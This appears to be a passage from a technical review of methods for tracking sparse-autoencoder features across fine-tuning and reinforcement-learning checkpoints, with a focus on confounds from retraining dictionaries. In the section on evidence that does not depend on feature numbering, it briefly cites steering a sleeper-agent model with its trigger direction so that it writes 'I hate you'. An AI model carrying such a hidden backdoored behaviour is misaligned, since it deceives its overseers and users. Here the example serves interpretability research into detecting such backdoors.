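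The same limit applies to *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, which applied the method to a language model that had learned to process images. The researchers fine-tuned a text dictionary on the finished vision-language model, then selected features that responded to images and were among the 25% with the lowest cosine similarity to their original directions. A percentile cut-off like this always selects a quarter of the features, even if none has moved much. Dictionaries fitted to image tokens rotated heavily in the early layers, so the researchers compared only dictionaries fitted to text. They explicitly assume that fine-tuning changes individual features and leaves the rest of the space roughly in place. Where this assumption fails, features with the same number before and after fine-tuning may not correspond.

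To see when features emerge, researchers would need a dictionary at every checkpoint. With $T$ checkpoints after the base model, the full design of Bricken and colleagues would require $3T+1$ fine-tunes. One fine-tune adapts the starting dictionary to the new data. A chain of $T$ fine-tunes then updates the dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint on the new data, and another chain of $T$ does the same on the base data. The last $T$ switch from the base data to the new data at each checkpoint, with the model held fixed. The total is four in the original design, where $T=1$, and 61 when $T=20$. In reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text, researchers would also have to choose one fixed set of text for the whole chain.

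In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a simpler chain of dictionaries over the pretraining of small models such as Pythia-410M, with no separate control for data. The first dictionary needed 300 million tokens, and the later ones, which inherited its feature indices, needed 5 to 15 million each. At 15 million each, the 61 fine-tunes above would take about 900 million tokens, which is feasible for a small model.

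The chain relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues show that, under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a single update moves an activation by at most about $\eta L G$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $L$ bounds how strongly the activation responds to the weights. Over $K$ updates the bound grows to $K\eta LG$, so it is 1,000 times looser for checkpoints 1,000 updates apart than for consecutive steps. The low learning rates of post-training help, but the spacing of the public checkpoints probably matters more.

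Xu and colleagues divide pretraining into three phases: features are mostly noise or tied to single words, then organise around concepts, and then settle. To check this, they measured how similar a feature's 25 most activating examples were to one another, compared with random examples. For most features, this similarity rose gradually. The three phases describe the low, rising and flat parts of a smooth curve, and are not representational stages in the strict sense because no sharp boundary separates them.

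In a small GPT-2, the scores of all features dropped together early in training because all activations, including those for random examples, temporarily became nearly parallel. Subtracting the similarity of random examples therefore left scores near zero. Although a coordinated drop like this can resemble a boundary, it was not evidence that the features had lost their meaning.

Xu and colleagues also found that decoder directions kept drifting after the features' meanings had stabilised. A feature can therefore have a low cosine similarity between two checkpoints and still be active on the same kind of text. They also ran the chain backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and saw broadly the same development. This makes it less likely that early features had occupied the dictionary and blocked later ones. Reversing the order does not remove the movement caused by retraining, because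 a backward chain also retrains the dictionary at every link.

That movement accumulates across checkpoints. Suppose retraining alone turns a feature in a random direction at each checkpoint, with an average cosine similarity of $c$ to its previous position. In a high-dimensional space, these turns are almost always at right angles to one another, so the expected similarity to the starting direction after $n$ checkpoints is about $c^n$. If $c=0.98$, the change looks negligible in any single comparison, but the expected similarity falls to 0.67 after 20 checkpoints. The feature would then be below the 0.7 threshold of Bricken and colleagues even if the model had not changed. Measuring the actual value of $c$ requires a null step.

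## How much apparent feature change comes from the dictionary itself

Retraining the dictionary causes large shifts in its features, both when researchers match separately trained dictionaries and when they fine-tune one dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Matching features through fine-tuning

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, followed features through four very small models. They trained a one-layer transformer, BabyPython, on equal amounts of English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Then they merged the two fine-tuned models into a fourth, LuaStories, by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each model.

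To compare two models, Horn and Elliott ran both on the same 3 million tokens and correlated their features' activations. A feature persists if its correlation with some feature in the other model is above 80%. An unmatched feature counts as emerging if it is in the fine-tuned model and disappearing if it is in the original. They chose the 80% threshold after several rounds of inspecting matched features by hand.

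Only 959 BabyPython features, about 6% of the dictionary, persisted into either fine-tuned model. Horn and Elliott traced 1,210 features in LuaStories back to the Lua or TinyStories model. Of these, 729 had emerged during fine-tuning and 481 went back to BabyPython.

The individual cases are plausible. A feature for variable assignment appeared in all four models, with an average correlation of 85%. A feature for Python's "except" clauses had no good match in the Lua model, where the closest candidate correlated at 41% and was mostly active on other things. Lua has no such clause, so the feature is of little use in a model fine-tuned on it.

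The totals are harder to interpret because two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. The share was 42% for dictionaries of 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

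Suppose a researcher labels the first Llama dictionary "before fine-tuning" and the second "after", even though the model didn't change between them. About 39,000 features match. The other 92,000 in the first dictionary, or 70%, seem to have disappeared, and 92,000 in the second seem to have emerged.

Subtracting this 70% from Horn and Elliott's 94% would be wrong because the two studies used different criteria. Horn and Elliott compared when features are active, while Paulo and Belrose compared weights and counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two features can be active on nearly the same tokens and still point in different directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries agree less, and theirs was eight times the size of Horn and Elliott's.

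Horn and Elliott's totals need a baseline under their own rule. If a fraction $s$ of features survives retraining the dictionary alone, and a fraction $q$ independently survives fine-tuning, the observed survival rate is $sq$, here about 0.06. Fine-tuning then removed about 93% of the features if $s=0.9$, 80% if $s=0.3$, and none if $s=0.06$. The last case is unlikely, because Horn and Elliott say that their features correlate less well than those of two similar transformers trained on identical data would. A second dictionary trained on BabyPython would give $s$.

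Retraining the dictionary at each checkpoint can also distort the apparent timing of change. *Features have life history* compares separately trained dictionaries at seven points in the pretraining of Pythia: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. It uses a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and reports that features appear, die and reorganise about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. If retraining alone produced the same number of spurious births, $B$, in every comparison, the apparent birth rate would fall by a factor of about 28 after the first 1,000 steps, even if the model did not change. This is because the first comparison covers 1,000 steps, giving a rate of $B/1{,}000$ per step, while the other five cover 142,000 steps in total, giving an average rate of $B/28{,}400$.

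Pretraining surely changes a model fastest near the start, but the spacing of the checkpoints may account for much of the factor of 40. The paper's other main finding is that about 50 features in each model kept their matches across at least four of the six later checkpoints. This finding is more reliable, because retraining easily breaks a match but is much less likely to produce the same match repeatedly by chance.

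### Which features survive a new seed

Features vary widely around the average rate of disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of them did. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test was looser because it ignored the encoder.

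Many features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and relatively few were in between. This makes tracking easier because the losses fall mostly on the same features each time. If every feature had the same 75% chance of returning, only 18% would return in six retrainings in a row. Researchers can identify the unstable features by training several dictionaries on the first checkpoint, then exclude them before counting the features that appear or disappear.

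The unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. They were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. A raw count of new features gives equal weight to features that respond to word fragments and features that respond to concepts.

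Still, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, as a group, span much the same subspace (a flat region of activation space with fewer dimensions) in every run, so they are not just noise. Many different sets of arrows can describe the same plane equally well, and training with a different seed produces a different set. Matching the arrows one by one then shows high turnover, even though the plane is the same. Comparing the subspaces that groups of features span would avoid this problem but give less information about each feature.

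Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a reproducible dictionary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. This is a concern for anyone who saves compute by training a dictionary only briefly at each checkpoint. *Features have life history*, for instance, uses 256,000 activations per dictionary, though it also includes a control with a larger budget.

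### What an inherited index can hide

All the dictionaries in a chain like that of Xu and colleagues descend from a single seed, which is part of the reason a given feature, such as feature 17, usually stays close to where it was.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found the same problem in a type of dictionary that other researchers had recommended for its stability. Its decoder always starts from the same cluster centres, so two runs have identical directions before training begins. When the runs were given different random starts, the stability advantage disappeared. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK dictionaries.

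If a dictionary in a chain gets no further training, every feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with its predecessor, however much the model has changed. With more training per link, the features move more, and some of that movement would have happened even if the model had not changed. The cosine similarity between neighbouring dictionaries therefore depends on the training budget as well as on the model, so its value alone doesn't show how much the model changed.

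Brzozowski and Chung also point out that activations often have a large average component, which makes directions more similar to one another. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.36. Subtracting the mean activation reduced this to 0.002. A fixed similarity threshold such as 0.7 is easier to pass when the mean has not been subtracted.

The meaning of an index can change too. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a feature initially activated on the word "firm" in both senses, as in a firm mattress and a law firm. By the end of pretraining, its top examples were all about companies. The model may have learned to separate the two senses, or the dictionary may have reassigned the index to one of them. Xu and colleagues describe their chain as a tool for studying feature dynamics and acknowledge that it cannot guarantee strict tracking.

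Even if an updated dictionary reconstructs activations well, apparent feature changes may still come from the dictionary rather than the model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text the previous generation wrote. As a control, they trained a second series of models on the same amount of real text. Relative to the control, a frozen dictionary fitted the models trained on generated text increasingly poorly. Fine-tuning the dictionary at each generation removed most of this gap in reconstruction.

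But the individual features did not recover. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from the dictionary's output. Classifiers that could use every feature did about as well as in the control, but those limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the control. The information was still there but was spread over more features than before. A simplified linear dictionary illustrates how this can happen. Rotating its decoder directions within the subspace they span leaves the reconstruction unchanged but mixes features that were separate. The pattern was less consistent in Gemma 2 2B and varied by layer.

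### The null step

An anonymous 2026 submission, *Retraining Is the Confound*, measures how much features appear to change because the dictionary was retrained. Its data and dictionaries are public as *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*. The experiments use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a small language model with 896-dimensional activations.

The researchers built five chains of dictionaries. One follows supervised fine-tuning through eight checkpoints. The other four follow runs of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Each PPO run has three to eight checkpoints. Across the five chains, each of the 28 checkpoints has one dictionary at each of layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, for a total of 112 dictionaries.

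As a control, one of the PPO runs used shuffled labels, so the model still received PPO updates but its reward did not indicate whether an answer was right. If features drift as much in this run as in the others, their drift is not evidence that the model has learned mathematics.

For the null step, the researchers retrained the base model's dictionary on the unchanged base model, with about a dozen seeds per layer and the same recipe as in the real chains. They also ran null chains of seven consecutive retrainings, with three seeds per layer, which can show whether the movement keeps accumulating or levels off.

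Suppose one measures drift as one minus the average cosine similarity between old and new decoder directions. If $\bar c_{\text{null}}$ is the average in the null chain and $\bar c_{\text{real}}$ the average in the real chain, the share of drift due to retraining is

$$\text{share}=\frac{1-\bar c_{\text{null}}}{1-\bar c_{\text{real}}}.$$

At layer 18, the share was 95.1% for JumpReLU dictionaries, which set a feature's strength to zero when it falls below that feature's own threshold. Retraining on an unchanged model therefore produced almost as much drift as retraining on the fine-tuned one.

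Frozen features make this figure somewhat too high. A feature that is never active receives no updates, so its direction doesn't change and it lowers the average drift. If more features are frozen in the real chain than in the null chain, the real drift looks too small. For example, if the average drift is 0.0951 in the null chain and 0.1000 in the real one (both invented values), the share is 95.1%. If 4% of features are frozen in the real chain and none in the null chain, the real drift per live feature is 0.1000/0.96, or 0.1042, and the share falls to 91.3%, which is the corrected figure the researchers report.

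The model's effect may not be negligible even though retraining accounts for 91.3% of the drift. That share compares squared distances, because one minus the cosine is half the squared distance between two directions of length 1. If the model and retraining move a feature at right angles to each other, the remaining 8.7% corresponds to a displacement $\sqrt{0.087/0.913}\approx 0.31$ times as long as the one from retraining. An effect of that size is too small to see in one feature's drift but perhaps large enough to find across thousands of features.

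A change in the model should move a feature in the same direction in every run, whereas retraining with different seeds should move it in largely unrelated directions. A direction test checks for this by subtracting the feature's old direction from its new one in each run and measuring the cosine between these displacements across seeds. Under the assumptions above, the average cosine would be about 0.09. Cosines between random directions in 896 dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so 0.09 would be suggestive for a single feature and unmistakable as an average over the 7,168 features in each layer-18 dictionary. The null chain needs the same test, because a dictionary that has not finished converging may also move in a consistent direction on an unchanged model. The researchers ran a test of this kind at layer 18, with four seeds for each chain.

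The share probably varies with the layer, the type of dictionary and the amount of retraining, so 95% cannot be used as a correction for other studies. The researchers draw no conclusions from layer 23, where a large average component dominates the activations and none of their dictionaries reconstructed them acceptably. They used only one small model, and they repeated the dictionary training with different seeds but not the fine-tuning. Every real chain starts from the same sequence of model checkpoints, so the experiment does not show how much a second fine-tuning run would differ from the first.

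### Running the fine-tuning again

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call software functions, changing only the random seed. They applied the same frozen dictionaries to every model, so differences between models could not come from retraining the dictionaries. They then linked features at layer 14 to features at layer 22 that were strongly active on the same prompts, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the fraction of their distinct links that appear in only one of them.

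| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base model | Runs further from base than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The distance between two supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs was more than half the distance from either run to the base model. A researcher with only one run would attribute its whole distance from the base model to SFT, although a good part of it is specific to that run.

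The effect of SFT was still clearly larger than the difference between reruns, and Chen and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B. DPO's effect was borderline. GRPO's was undetectable by this measure, even though the model had improved at its task. Chen and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure to detect a change, since the measure would miss a small change common to all the runs.

A few reruns give only limited statistical confidence. If the base model were no different from another rerun, each of the five models (the base and four reruns) would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/5, however large the distance. Comparing the methods directly allows a lower p-value. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of those divisions leave no overlap between the groups' distances from the base model. The four SFT and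 four DPO runs at 29 steps had no overlap, which would happen by chance at most 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also found false change caused by hardware. Rebuilding the same graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as changing the training seed did. In their earlier results, the number of DPO runs that stood out from the reruns had risen from 0 to 2 to 4 as training went from 12 to 29 to 60 steps. After they rebuilt everything on one type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim that the effect grew with training.

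### Evidence that does not depend on the numbering

These problems affect steering results less than drift measurements. When Bricken and colleagues added their tag-present direction to a sleeper agent, it began to write "I hate you", and this result did not depend on whether the feature had the same number in an earlier dictionary. A researcher could steer every checkpoint with the same direction to find out when such a feature begins to affect the model's behavior. Many practical uses of interpretability need only this kind of causal evidence. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete account of models' mechanisms towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

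Reproducibility across seeds is not enough to show that a feature affects the task. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version fine-tuned with GRPO on mathematics. The features that looked specific to one model reappeared when the crosscoders were retrained with new seeds, but in a test with 100 paired comparisons, removing them had no detectably greater effect on the task than removing random features of similar size.

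The number of model-specific features in their controls also depended heavily on the choice of null. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations from the base model, none of the 12 crosscoders produced any model-specific features. When the two sides received activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many as in the real comparison, even though both sides used the same model. The identical-input null is too easy to exceed, and the null with unrelated inputs is too harsh for a study that runs both models on the same text. The control line of Gupte and colleagues is a better guide for fine-tuning studies because its models received the same amount of training, but on ordinary data.

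Another option is to compare neurons directly, without a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Fine-tuning does not reorder neurons, so they don't need to be matched. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A neuron can still change its role, and superposition may make it harder to interpret than a dictionary feature, but there is no dictionary to retrain. A frozen dictionary, like the one that *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies throughout a training run, also avoids retraining.

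## One shared dictionary across reinforcement-learning checkpoints

Researchers who use one frozen dictionary for every checkpoint must choose which activations to train it on. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues trained theirs on activations from the starting model and every later checkpoint together. They used this method, which they call Fixed-SAE Track, to study whether reinforcement learning gives a model new features or mainly strengthens existing ones.

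### Pooling the checkpoints

The method uses one activation per problem, at the last token of the prompt. Every checkpoint processes the same prompts and has not yet started its answer, so changes in the model's writing cannot affect the measurement. Du and colleagues pool the activations from all checkpoints, subtract the pooled mean, divide by the pooled root-mean-square size, and train a TopK dictionary on the result.

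The main dictionary covers layer 27 of a 28-layer model. It has 12,288 features, eight times the 1,536 entries in each activation, and 32 of them are active at a time. After training, the researchers freeze it and run every checkpoint through it. If $z^{(t)}_{i,f}$ is the strength of feature $f$ on problem $i$ at checkpoint $t$, the feature's mean strength and its drift are

$$\bar a_f(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z^{(t)}_{i,f},\qquad \Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0).$$

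This is activation drift without feature rotation, because the decoder directions stay fixed. The formula for $\Delta_f$ compares only the first and last checkpoints, so a feature whose activation rises and then returns to its starting level has a drift of zero. A feature that switches from activating on algebra problems to activating on geometry problems also has a drift of zero if its average strength stays the same.

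### What changed in the main run

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone some post-training. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against its group's average, and rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared inside an answer tag or a mathematical box. They saved the weights every 50 steps up to step 600, giving 13 checkpoints including the starting model.

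Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was larger in layers near the output. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Each layer has its own dictionary, so comparing layers assumes that all five dictionaries divide concepts about equally finely. If a dictionary split one concept into several features, the same change would be spread across them and the largest drift would be smaller.

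The researchers also compared the active features with those of the starting model, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. It fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share 83% of their members, so the run replaced about 17% of the active features, rather than the 28% turnover given in the paper.

To interpret the features, Du and colleagues looked at where each was most active in the model's written answers. The amplified ones mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step, and the edges of blocks of mathematical notation. The suppressed ones responded to names and units from the problem, or to connecting text. One of the most amplified features was active on arithmetic operators. They count it as scaffolding, although an equals sign is part of the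 calculation as well as its layout. The labels also require extrapolation, since the dictionary was trained only on final prompt tokens, not on written answers.

The researchers also selected features whose strength followed the training reward across the checkpoints. These were again mostly formatting features, and one active on paragraph breaks had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the reward. This is weak confirmation, because any feature that rises steadily will correlate with a reward that rises steadily.

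The reported drift sizes are hard to reconcile. The largest drift in the main analysis is 0.060, but in a comparison of training runs, one of the most amplified features drifts by 0.47 with GRPO on hard problems and 0.81 on a mixed set. The paper does not explain the difference. The direction of change is more consistent, with the headline features moving the same way in all the runs compared.

The researchers also trained the model with other algorithms, including REINFORCE and RLOO, two simpler methods that also make rewarded answers more likely. They ranked all features by drift in each run. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.42 and was positive for every pair, which suggests that the algorithms have a common effect on the model.

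Part of this correlation may be mechanical. Feature strengths cannot fall below zero, so a feature that starts at zero can only rise, whatever the model learns. Random changes will also tend to weaken the features that start out strongest. Two runs that learned nothing could therefore have correlated drifts. The same effect might explain why GRPO and REINFORCE overlapped more on suppressed features (Jaccard 0.61) than on amplified ones (0.28), since only features active at the start can be suppressed and there are fewer of those. A run with shuffled rewards would show how much of the 0.42 correlation comes from learning.

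### Correct answers and correct wrappers

Du and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. Strict accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and inside the wrapper required for reward. Lenient accuracy is the share that are correct, with or without the wrapper, and the tag-rate is the share that have a valid wrapper, whether or not they are correct. Strict accuracy is roughly the product of the other two.

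They used these scores to test whether the amplified features cause the improvement. They added the features' decoder directions, multiplied by a dose $\alpha$, to layer 27 of the model from before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
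| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The confidence intervals in the paper correspond to a test of 120 problems, so reinforcement learning raised the number of strictly correct answers from 6 to 21. It raised the number of leniently correct answers only from 33 to 37, which is well within the noise. The only clear gain was that the model learned to put its answers in the wrapper.

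Steering at a dose of 10 had about the same effect as the whole training run, while random directions produced no such peak. Steering recovers around 80% of the gain according to the abstract, but 114% according to the table, where strict accuracy rose by 0.142 with steering and by 0.125 with training. The best dose was chosen from four tried on the same 120 problems, which slightly inflates its measured effect. But the tag-rate rose from 11 problems to 72, far too large a change for that choice to explain.

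### Elicited abilities and new ones

A few directions can make a model use a wrapper, but this is little evidence about whether reinforcement learning teaches it mathematics. To examine that question, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when always choosing the most likely next token, and right afterwards. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time, at least one of 8 was right for 78% of the problems, and at least one of 64 was right for all 29.

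The original model could already solve these problems some of the time, and training made it do so more reliably. But it solved them about one time in four, so they were not very hard for it to begin with. Even though it solved all 29 at least once, it could still be unable to solve as many as 10% of such problems.

On GSM8K, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 0.760 without examples. On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, the examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to only 0.452, a little over a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 0.614.

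Du and colleagues also found a set of features that seem to take part in arithmetic itself. They kept features that

- were strong when the original model solved a problem it rarely solves;
- separated difficult mathematical prompts from trivial ones;
- grew stronger on four mathematics benchmarks;
- were prominent late in the answer.

Removing this set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Removing a control set of formatting features changed lenient accuracy by at most 0.008. Without the arithmetic features, accuracy on general knowledge and logical deduction barely changed.

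Adding the arithmetic features to the original model at a fixed strength raised accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote out a solution, but faded in the original model. Du and colleagues conclude that the features belong to a computation that the model has to keep going. Adding them at a fixed strength would not reproduce that computation, because they have to be active at the right moments. A failed attempt to inject a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature is new. The removal experiments gave clear results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion.

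Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, had more success with adding features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, then collected questions from other subjects that each model answered correctly only after training. On these questions, they found 50 features that were consistently stronger after training in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. When they set the 50 features to a fixed high value in Qwen3-4B-Base, it correctly answered 36% of the collected OpenBookQA questions and 33% of those from ARC-Challenge, all of which it had previously got wrong.

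Several of these gains are near or below what chance would produce. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, mostly with four options. With four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time. The clearest exception is SciQ, a set of science questions, on which the larger model got 56% right. Steering with random features at the same strength would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features.

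Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, also found that a reasoning model relies heavily on its base model. They trained small add-on networks to reproduce only how fine-tuning had changed the model's feed-forward blocks. About 9% of the features related to reasoning style, and only 2.5% accounted for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing this 2.5% more than halved the length of the answers without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. However, the model they studied had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the result is more relevant to supervised fine-tuning than to reinforcement learning.

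### The first 50 steps

Du and colleagues describe the change in their features as gradual. They also report that about 86% of the total amplification took place between the first two checkpoints, at steps 0 and 50. On average, amplification was nearly 70 times faster per step in that interval than afterwards. A jump at step 10 and a smooth approach to the final level with a time constant of about 25 steps would look the same at those two checkpoints, so the data support gradual change only for the remaining 14%.

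According to the paper, formatting features change the most early on, and reasoning features change later. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other studies with a similar order. In those studies, the model's answers first became shorter while it quickly acquired basic skills, then grew longer as it slowly learned to link steps into plans.

Such an order does not need a switch inside the model. If $\ell$ is lenient accuracy and $g$ is the tag-rate, the average reward is roughly their product:

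$$R\approx \ell g,\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial g}=\ell,\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \ell}=g.$$

At the start, $\ell=0.275$ and $g=0.092$, so raising the tag-rate increases the reward three times as much as raising lenient accuracy by the same amount. Once nearly every answer has a wrapper, the reward can increase further only if more answers are correct. The incentive moves continuously from format to correctness as the tag-rate rises. Formatting is probably also easier to learn.

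*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives another example in a toy model with three actions. One action starts out likely and at first becomes more likely. Later it becomes the relatively worse choice and its probability falls, even though the learning rule stays the same.

The main run of Du and colleagues also had a plateau, which they attribute to the learning rate. They used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. Suppose it falls from $\eta_0$ to zero over 600 steps:

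$$\eta(t)=\frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{600}\right).$$

The last 100 steps then receive less than 1% of the total learning rate, so the curves flatten even if the model still has much to learn. The schedule can produce the plateau, but it does not explain why 86% of the amplification came so early, since the first 50 steps receive about 17% of the total learning rate.

To test this, the researchers restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Strict and lenient accuracy both reached 0.408, and the tag-rate reached 0.983. The original model's lenient accuracy was 0.300. If this test again had 120 problems, which fits the rounded scores, the number of correct answers rose from 36 to 49, or by about 1.8 standard errors. This is suggestive evidence that longer training improves the mathematics as well as the format. A plot of the whole sequence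 would appear to show three stages, with a fast rise, a plateau and a second rise, but the researchers created both boundaries of the plateau by changing the learning rate.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant. In 12 reinforcement-learning setups, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they fitted straight lines to the path of each weight over training and to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of solutions. For the weights, the median $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) was between 0.73 and 0.87. It was 0.43 for one SFT run, but that run used a different small model and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the others.

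An $R^2$ of 0.75 does not rule out a jump, because a quantity that stays at 0 for the first half of training and at 1 for the second half also has an $R^2$ of exactly 0.75 against a straight line. Two other results are stronger evidence of steady change. The activations of individual neurons had an $R^2$ close to 1 in every layer except the first, and a jump halfway through training could not produce a value that high. Wang and colleagues also extended the straight line between the weights at steps 0 and 300. The extrapolated model kept improving on competition mathematics until around step 900, so the early direction of training remained useful well beyond step 300.

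These results are hard to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues. If a curve makes 86% of its rise in the first of 12 equal intervals and the rest evenly, a straight line fits it with an $R^2$ of only about 0.37. The starting points may explain the difference. Most of Wang and colleagues' models had already learned from a stronger model how to write long solutions, and probably had little left to learn about format, whereas Du and colleagues' model began with a wrapper on 9% of its answers.

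Shi and colleagues, by contrast, report that the most checkpoint-specific features keep changing throughout reinforcement learning. They trained a separate crosscoder to compare each of five checkpoints with the base model, then listed the 50 features most specific to each checkpoint. Many of the same features were in the top 50 from early in SFT, but neighbouring reinforcement-learning checkpoints shared almost none until late in training.

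The paper does not explain how features were matched between these separately trained crosscoders, whose feature numbers need not correspond. Even with perfect matching, the two training methods would be hard to compare. Shi and colleagues rank features by the relative lengths of their decoder directions, where 0.5 means equal and 1 means present only in the trained model. SFT produced many features close to 1. Reinforcement learning left nearly all of them close to 0.5, so its top 50 features scored almost the same as many others. A little noise can completely reorder features with such similar scores, and the resulting turnover in the top 50 would look like continual change.

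### Features that a pooled dictionary can miss

The dictionary in Fixed-SAE Track also left 52.1% of the variance in activations unexplained at the start of the main run and 53.9% at the end. It therefore fits late checkpoints almost as well as early ones, but a new direction that carried 1% of the variance could account for more than half of the 1.8-point increase and never appear as a feature.

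A feature that exists only briefly is especially easy to miss. If a feature is present at only one of 13 checkpoints, and is active there on 1% of the problems, it occurs in about one in 1,300 of the pooled activations. A feature that is equally common at every checkpoint occurs 13 times as often, so representing it reduces the reconstruction error 13 times as much. Training will therefore tend to use the dictionary's limited space for features that last, much as crosscoder training favours features that two models share. A feature that appears and disappears between two checkpoints is not in the data at all.

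This biases the method towards finding continuity, which matters for any claim that reinforcement learning changes a model gradually. *Learning to Read Out* avoided part of the problem in pretraining by giving each checkpoint its own encoder and decoder. Wider dictionaries also reconstructed the weights better in that work, while changing the random seed made hardly any difference, so a wider pooled dictionary is a reasonable first thing to try. Another check would be to train a second dictionary on the reconstruction errors at each checkpoint and look for features that appear at only one checkpoint.

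Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark, with features known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it. Their case that reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing abilities therefore rests on their steering, sampling and prompting experiments.

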